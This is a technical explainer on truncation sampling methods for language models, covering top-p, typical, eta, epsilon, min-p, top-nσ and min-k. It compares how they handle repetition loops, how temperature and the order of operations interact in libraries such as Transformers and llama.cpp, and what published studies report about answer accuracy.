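Suppose a loop token has a probability of 0.93 and three alternatives have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The entropy is 0.33 nats. The loop token's surprisal is 0.07 nats, which is 0.26 from the entropy, and the most likely alternative's is 3.51 nats, which is 3.18 away. Locally typical sampling therefore selects the loop token first. With τ = 0.92, it keeps only that token, so the loop continues. With τ = 0.95, it also keeps the alternative at 0.03.

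With each method at its best MAUVE setting for GPT-2 Large, top-p (p = 0.95) keeps the loop token and the first rival, which gives a 3.1% chance of escaping the loop. Eta sampling (ε = 0.0006) keeps all four tokens, which gives a 7% chance. If every position in a three-token phrase had these probabilities, the chance of ten more copies would be 100% under typical sampling (τ = 0.92), 39% under top-p and 11% under eta sampling.

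The example does not give a general threshold for typical sampling, because a low τ can have opposite effects. At τ = 0.2, the rule keeps only the top token of HEAVY-TAILED, which would lock the model into a loop there, but it drops the top token in the toy case, which would force the model out of the loop.

### Corrupted prompts on GPT-2

Hewitt and colleagues tested in 2022 how well each rule escapes from repetition that is already in the prompt. They took the 101 most-read biographies on Wikipedia, cut each one off after 35 words and repeated its last three tokens five more times. One prompt ended with "and media proprietor" six times in a row. For each prompt, they generated five continuations of up to 512 words and counted the share that kept repeating:

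| Rule | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
| Typical | 51% | 61% | 56% | 37% |
| Epsilon | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Eta | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

A continuation counted as repetitive if its average surprisal was below 1. This could in principle penalise a rule just for writing predictable text, but the threshold is low. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, GPT-2 Large with top-p at 0.95 produced ordinary text with a perplexity of about 13, or an average surprisal of about 2.6 nats.

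The large gap between the mass budgets and the probability floors fits the lock criteria. On GPT-2 Large, top-p at 0.95 removes every alternative once the loop token's probability reaches 0.95, while eta sampling can keep an alternative until it reaches 0.9994. The 26% for eta sampling shows how strong the feedback was, since fewer than 1% of loops would have survived 512 tokens if the rule had left a 1% chance of escape at each one. The loop tokens must often have had probabilities above 99%, or the model must have fallen back into repetition after leaving it.

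Most of the difference between typical sampling and top-p comes from their settings. On the two smaller models, p and τ were both about 0.9, and the repetition rates differed by at most three points. On the two larger ones, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.92, and typical sampling repeated about ten points more often. Hewitt and colleagues give the same explanation. Similarly, epsilon sampling's lead over eta sampling on the small and large models comes from epsilon's lower floor. On XL, where both used 0.0003, the rates were 11% and 12%.

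### Repetition in stories and summaries

Meister and colleagues reported that typical sampling reduced repetition compared with top-p and top-k, which seems to contradict these results. Their metric, REP, measures the share of tokens that already occurred shortly before, averaged over windows of 16, 32 and 128 tokens. Ordinary text scores well above zero because words like *the* recur often.

| Method | Stories | Summaries |
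|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

With τ and p both set to 0.95, typical sampling repeated at least as much as top-p. In the table, it repeated less than top-k and top-p at 0.9. The stronger evidence that typical sampling reduces repetition comes from a wider range of settings. Many values of p and k produced stories with too much repetition, while most values of τ gave scores close to those of human text.

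One would expect this from the tokens each rule keeps. At a low p, top-p often keeps only the most probable token and behaves like greedy decoding, which is prone to loops. At a low τ, typical sampling often drops the most probable token when the model has several plausible options, so it is less likely to write the predictable sentences that start a loop. When p and τ are 0.9 or above, the range Hewitt and colleagues compared, the two rules mostly keep the same tokens.

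The prompts also differed. Meister and colleagues started from ordinary story prompts and news articles, so their score mostly reflects whether repetition begins. Hewitt and colleagues started with six copies of a phrase, so their test measures whether repetition stops. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) used Pythia models to compare loops that arose after ordinary sentences with loops they induced by repeating a phrase in the prompt. Top-p became much less effective at breaking a loop as the prompt contained more copies of the phrase. With induced loops, the output stayed close to the greedy loop even at high values of p, whereas the repeated wording varied more after ordinary sentences.

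Typical sampling with a low τ may therefore help prevent loops but not help end them. The rule must keep the loop token once its probability exceeds 1 − τ, which is 0.8 when τ = 0.2. Hewitt and colleagues ran their repetition test only with τ at 0.9 or 0.92, so their results do not show how often typical sampling would escape a loop at the lower setting.

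## Temperature, order of operations and answer accuracy

Temperature changes the probabilities that most truncation rules depend on, so the kept set can differ according to whether the software applies the temperature before truncating or afterwards. At temperature T, a token's probability q(x) becomes

q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T), with the sum running over the vocabulary.

At T = 2, this means taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

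Applying the temperature to PEAKED changes its probabilities from 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 to 0.704, 0.102, 0.072, 0.051, 0.039 and 0.032. If the temperature comes first, top-p at 0.95 keeps five tokens, because the first four total only 0.93, and the model produces the top token in 73% of draws. If truncation comes first, top-p keeps only the top token, because its original probability of 0.96 already exceeds 0.95. Temperature has no effect when only one token remains, so the model produces that token every time.

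### Kept sets at a temperature of 2

The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps at T = 1 and T = 2 when temperature is applied before truncation. If truncation is applied first, each rule keeps its T = 1 number of tokens at every temperature.

| Distribution | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Typical, τ = 0.95 | Eta, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 1, then 5 | 1, then 5 | 6, then 6 |
| STEPPED | 10, then 11 | 10, then 11 | 12, then 12 |
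| UNIFORM | 9,500 at both | 9,500 at both | 10,000 at both |
| HEAVY-TAILED | 3,501, then 3,798 | 3,501, then 3,874 | 1, then 4,001 |

Raising the temperature never shrinks the nucleus, because it lowers the total probability of the k most probable tokens for every k. With typical sampling, however, raising the temperature can remove the most probable token. On HEAVY-TAILED at T = 2, the strong token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.019, and the 4,000 weak tokens total 0.981. The entropy is 8.23 nats, close to the weak tokens' surprisal of 8.31 and far from the strong token's 3.96. Typical sampling therefore takes the weak tokens first and reaches the 0.95 probability threshold without the strong one.

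Changing the temperature can also replace one token in the typical set with another, which changing τ cannot do. On STEPPED at τ = 0.2, the rule keeps the tokens with original probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 at T = 1. At T = 2, it drops the 0.10 token and adds the 0.07 token.

On HEAVY-TAILED, the higher entropy lowers eta sampling's floor from 0.00056 to 0.000008, while the probability of each weak token rises to 0.000245, so the rule goes from keeping one token to keeping all 4,001. Epsilon sampling at 0.0009 would keep only the strong token at both temperatures. Hewitt and colleagues lowered the floor at high entropy to preserve variety in open contexts, but it falls in the same way when the user's temperature setting raises the entropy.

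Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect, making top-p keep fewer tokens. At T = 0.7, the weak tokens of HEAVY-TAILED hold only 1.6% of the probability, so top-p at 0.95 keeps just the strong token. On STEPPED it keeps eight tokens instead of ten. This is also why a low temperature made it easier for the model to get stuck in repetition loops.

### Default orders

Two widely used programs for running open models apply temperature and truncation in opposite orders by default. Chen and Wang report that Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, applies the temperature first, while llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, truncates first. The inference engine mistral.rs applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, according to its documentation, *Sampling parameters*.

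The blog post *Sampling args in llama-server* lists the full default sequence in llama.cpp as two kinds of repetition penalty, top-nσ, top-k, typical sampling, top-p, min-p, XTC (another sampler) and finally temperature. Some of these steps may be switched off, but active steps can change what later ones keep. The server version that La Rosa used for most of the study described below had defaults of k = 40 for top-k, p = 0.95 for top-p and b = 0.05 for min-p.

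With those defaults, top-k can greatly change which tokens top-p keeps from a heavy-tailed distribution. Top-k reduces HEAVY-TAILED to the strong token and 39 weak ones, with a total probability of 0.604. Renormalisation raises the strong token's probability to 0.993, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token. Without top-k, it would have kept 3,501 tokens. An experiment that sets p = 0.95 in llama.cpp and leaves the other defaults on may therefore be measuring the effect of top-k.

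### How Transformers implements the rules

The source code published by Hugging Face (2024) specifies several details that the original papers do not. All four rules below have a setting called `min_tokens_to_keep`, which is 1 by default.

| Rule | Parameter | Token at the boundary | Suggested values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | `top_p` | keeps the token that reaches p | 0.9 to 0.95 |
| Typical | `typical_p` | keeps the token that reaches τ, and any tied with it | none (0.9 is the default in the code) |
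| Epsilon | `epsilon_cutoff` | keeps a token exactly at the floor | 0.0003 to 0.0009 |
| Eta | `eta_cutoff` | keeps a token exactly at the floor | 0.0003 to 0.004 |

The top-p code sorts the tokens from least to most probable, adds up their probabilities in that order, and removes tokens as long as the running total is at most 1 − p. Apart from rounding, this gives the same result as adding tokens from the most probable down and stopping once their total is at least p.

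The typical-sampling code finds the token that brings the cumulative probability to τ and removes only tokens whose surprisal is further from the entropy than that token's, so tokens tied with it are kept. On UNIFORM at τ = 0.95, the library's typical sampling therefore keeps all 10,000 tokens, while its top-p code drops about 500. If a user raises the minimum number of tokens to keep, typical sampling keeps those closest to the entropy, while top-p keeps the most probable.

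Hugging Face illustrates typical sampling with a small model, BLOOMZ-560M, and the prompt "1, 2, 3". Greedy decoding continues with 4, 5 and so on. At τ = 0.1, typical sampling excludes the most likely token, 4, and the output becomes "1, 2, 3 and 5".

Ties also matter for top-k and epsilon sampling. Top-k removes only tokens that score below the k-th highest, so with k = 10 it keeps all of UNIFORM. Epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.0009 also keeps all of it, because its fallback keeps every token tied with the top one. Both results depend on the probabilities being exactly equal. If one token were slightly more probable than the others, epsilon sampling would keep only that token.

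For eta sampling, the documentation gives the floor as min(ε, √(ε exp(−h))), with the exponential inside the square root. Hewitt and colleagues' formula puts it outside, as √ε exp(−h). On UNIFORM with ε = 0.0009, the documented version gives a floor of 0.0003, which is above every token's probability, while the original gives 0.000003. The documentation cites Hewitt and colleagues' paper for the rule, so the difference is probably due to a misplaced bracket.

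### Where each rule is available

Top-p is available almost everywhere, but typical and eta sampling are mostly options for people who run open models themselves. Hugging Face's Transformers library offers all three rules. *用于生成的工具*, the Chinese edition of its generation reference, still includes epsilon and eta sampling in the development version that follows release 5.8.1. The default sampler sequence in llama.cpp includes typical sampling but not eta sampling. Eta sampling is also missing from llama-cpp-d's *SamplerChain* reference (2026), which lists the samplers in a D-language interface to llama.cpp. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had neither typical sampling nor a way to reorder the samplers in April 2025, according to *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025).

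The order of operations makes no difference at T = 1, which was the default temperature in OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces in July 2026. It can matter at the lower defaults for open models, such as 0.8 in llama.cpp and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at the 0.15 that Mistral AI recommends for some of its models.

### Rules whose kept set ignores temperature

Applying temperature after truncation doesn't change which tokens a rule keeps. Some rules keep the same tokens even if temperature is applied first. Top-k is the simplest example, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

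Top-nσ keeps every token whose score is within nσ of the highest score, where σ is the standard deviation of scores over the whole vocabulary. Dividing all scores by T scales the gaps and σ equally, so temperature doesn't change which tokens are kept. At T = 1, a token whose score is nσ below the highest is exp(−nσ) times as probable as the top token, so top-nσ is the same as min-p with b = exp(−nσ), calculated at that temperature. If σ is 2 and n is 1, b is about 0.135.

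Min-p can keep more tokens at high temperatures if temperature is applied first, because it then keeps every token whose original probability is at least b^T times the top token's. At T = 2, b = 0.1 has the same effect as b = 0.01 at T = 1, and the rule keeps three tokens of PEAKED instead of one.

Min-k, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for a sudden drop in the scores. It sorts them from highest to lowest and, for each rank i, calculates

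(score at rank i − score at rank i + 1) / (i × range),

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The rule cuts after the rank with the largest value. In the toy case, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Leaving out the range, which is the same at every rank, the values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so Min-k keeps *all* and *the*.

For flat distributions, a fallback keeps a minimum number of tokens, equal to 3 divided by the range of the scores, rounded down. Ding and colleagues prove that temperature does not change the position of the drop, but their proof leaves out the fallback. Dividing the toy scores by T = 2 halves their range from 1.7 to 0.85, which raises the minimum from one token to three and adds *your* to the kept set. Ding and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by truncating before applying the temperature. The effect should be small with a real vocabulary,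 where scores cover a much wider range. With a range of 30, the minimum would not reach two tokens until T = 20.

### Accuracy at ordinary temperatures

Most evidence for newer truncation rules comes from temperatures that few people use. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (September 2026), Francesco La Rosa tested whether truncation improves answers at the usual settings. The study covered thirteen open instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

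The models answered 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times per sampling configuration. Each model wrote out its reasoning before its answer, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. All thirteen models ran with greedy decoding and plain sampling. Ten also ran with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ with n = 1. For top-p and min-p, La Rosa tried applying temperature before truncation and after it. The study did not include typical or eta sampling.

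Under plain sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table shows the six, followed by two of the more stable models:

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Rise in answers cut off at the limit, 0.7 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 75 points |
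| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 82 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 13 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 38 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 21 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 29 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 2 points |

In all six fragile models, the share of answers that reached the length limit or contained no readable choice rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. One response from Llama-3.1-8B began by explaining how to calculate gross profit and ended in a string of unrelated words such as "sieve", "sediment" and "conduit". On GSM8K, where answers are shorter, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 12 points.

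The HEAVY-TAILED distribution shows how such a small change in temperature can have this effect. Its weak tokens account for 1.6% of draws at T = 0.7, 40% at T = 1 and 83% at T = 1.3. Real distributions are rarely this extreme, but a model has many chances to draw a bad token in an answer of several hundred tokens.

Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hermes-3-8B lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, although the two share the same base model and differ only in their later training. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost the same amount in Transformers as in llama.cpp, which La Rosa used for the main tests, so the collapse was not specific to llama.cpp.

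### What truncation recovered

At T = 1.3, every truncation rule improved the accuracy of the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, in per cent, with plain sampling at 0.7 for comparison:

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Hermes-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 0.7 | 47.8 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Plain sampling, T = 1.3 | 7.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 | 26.7 |
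| Top-k | 26.8 | 34.7 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| Top-p, temperature first | 16.0 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| Top-p, truncation first | 37.5 | 43.3 | 54.0 | 44.7 |
| Min-p, temperature first | 39.5 | 46.0 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Min-p, truncation first | 43.5 | 44.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 |
| Top-nσ | 48.8 | 38.7 | 59.3 | 40.0 |

The plain-sampling figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from separate runs or, for Llama-3.1-8B, from an average over versions stored at different numerical precisions.

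The best rule for each model brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7 on both benchmarks. No rule was best for all four models. La Rosa identified the best rule for each model after seeing the results, so a user who chose one in advance should expect a smaller recovery.

For Llama-3.1-8B, truncating before applying temperature instead of after raised top-p's accuracy from 16.0% to 37.5%. This closed about two thirds of the gap with top-nσ, so much of top-nσ's advantage on this model came from choosing which tokens to keep independently of temperature.

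Truncation did not clearly improve accuracy where accuracy remained stable. La Rosa compared truncation rules with plain sampling in 96 cases, using six stable models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and almost every difference was within 3 points of zero. The 95% upper bound on the largest gain was 9.0 points, so the study excludes large improvements, but a real gain of two or three points would be hard to detect with 50 questions per benchmark.

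Llama-3.1-8B was the exception at ordinary temperatures, having already lost accuracy at T = 1. Min-p and top-nσ each raised its MMLU-Pro score at that temperature by about 11 points. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 would have recovered most of the loss.

On the seven models in the main test, the order of operations changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Hermes-3-8B, which was not among them, scored 54.7% on MMLU-Pro at T = 0.7 when top-p came first and 41.3% when temperature came first. This difference may be due to chance, since truncating first at temperatures below 1 keeps at least as many tokens as applying temperature first, and there is no obvious reason for that to improve accuracy.

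The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, because the benchmark is sorted by subject and the study used the first 50. A second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results for the three models that La Rosa retested. The main tests also ran with extended thinking switched off. In a small check with thinking on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro as temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, compared with 2.7 points with thinking off, so long reasoning may be more sensitive to temperature.

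### Errors that truncation leaves in place

A model can also finish its answer but get it wrong because of one badly chosen token. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, looked for such tokens in 100 correct mathematics answers that Llama-3.1-8B produced with greedy decoding. At positions where the model's first choice was a whole number, they measured how much accuracy fell if the model sampled the token there and then continued greedily. In one problem about sports equipment, the model reached the correct total of 115 when it wrote that the cleats cost 20, but got 105 when it wrote 30.

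The risk was greatest at some high-entropy positions, where truncation often cannot remove a wrong number because the model gives it a substantial probability. Troshin and colleagues compared top-p, top-k, min-p, epsilon sampling and a method that adjusts the temperature according to entropy, and found that none clearly offered the best trade-off between accuracy and variety. They got better results by training a small classifier to detect risky positions and switching to greedy decoding there.

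### Very high temperatures

Differences between rules become large above the usual range. Ding and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 76.3 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 0 |
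| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

The model matters here too. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all five rules still scored above 91% at T = 3.

Top-k's collapse shows that a kept set can be too large even if it doesn't depend on temperature. If a rule keeps all six tokens of PEAKED, raising the temperature to T = 10 lowers the top token's probability from 0.96 to 0.25. Min-k keeps only the top token of PEAKED, STEPPED and HEAVY-TAILED, so temperature has no effect on these distributions. Some of min-k's stability therefore probably comes from behaving like greedy decoding at many steps.

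Ding and colleagues also tested eta sampling on creative writing, using a language model to compare each rule's text with the output of greedy decoding. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eta sampling won 52.6% of comparisons at T = 1 and none at T = 3, while min-p won 53.4% and 51.6%. Min-k had the highest win rates, at 58.6% and 53.6%. But when four people compared min-k's text with top-nσ's, the difference in their preferences was not statistically significant.

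Eta sampling failed at T = 3, as one would expect if the software applied the temperature first. The higher temperature adds entropy, which lowers the probability floor while the tail gains probability. If the software had truncated first, the floor and the set of kept tokens would have been the same as at T = 1.
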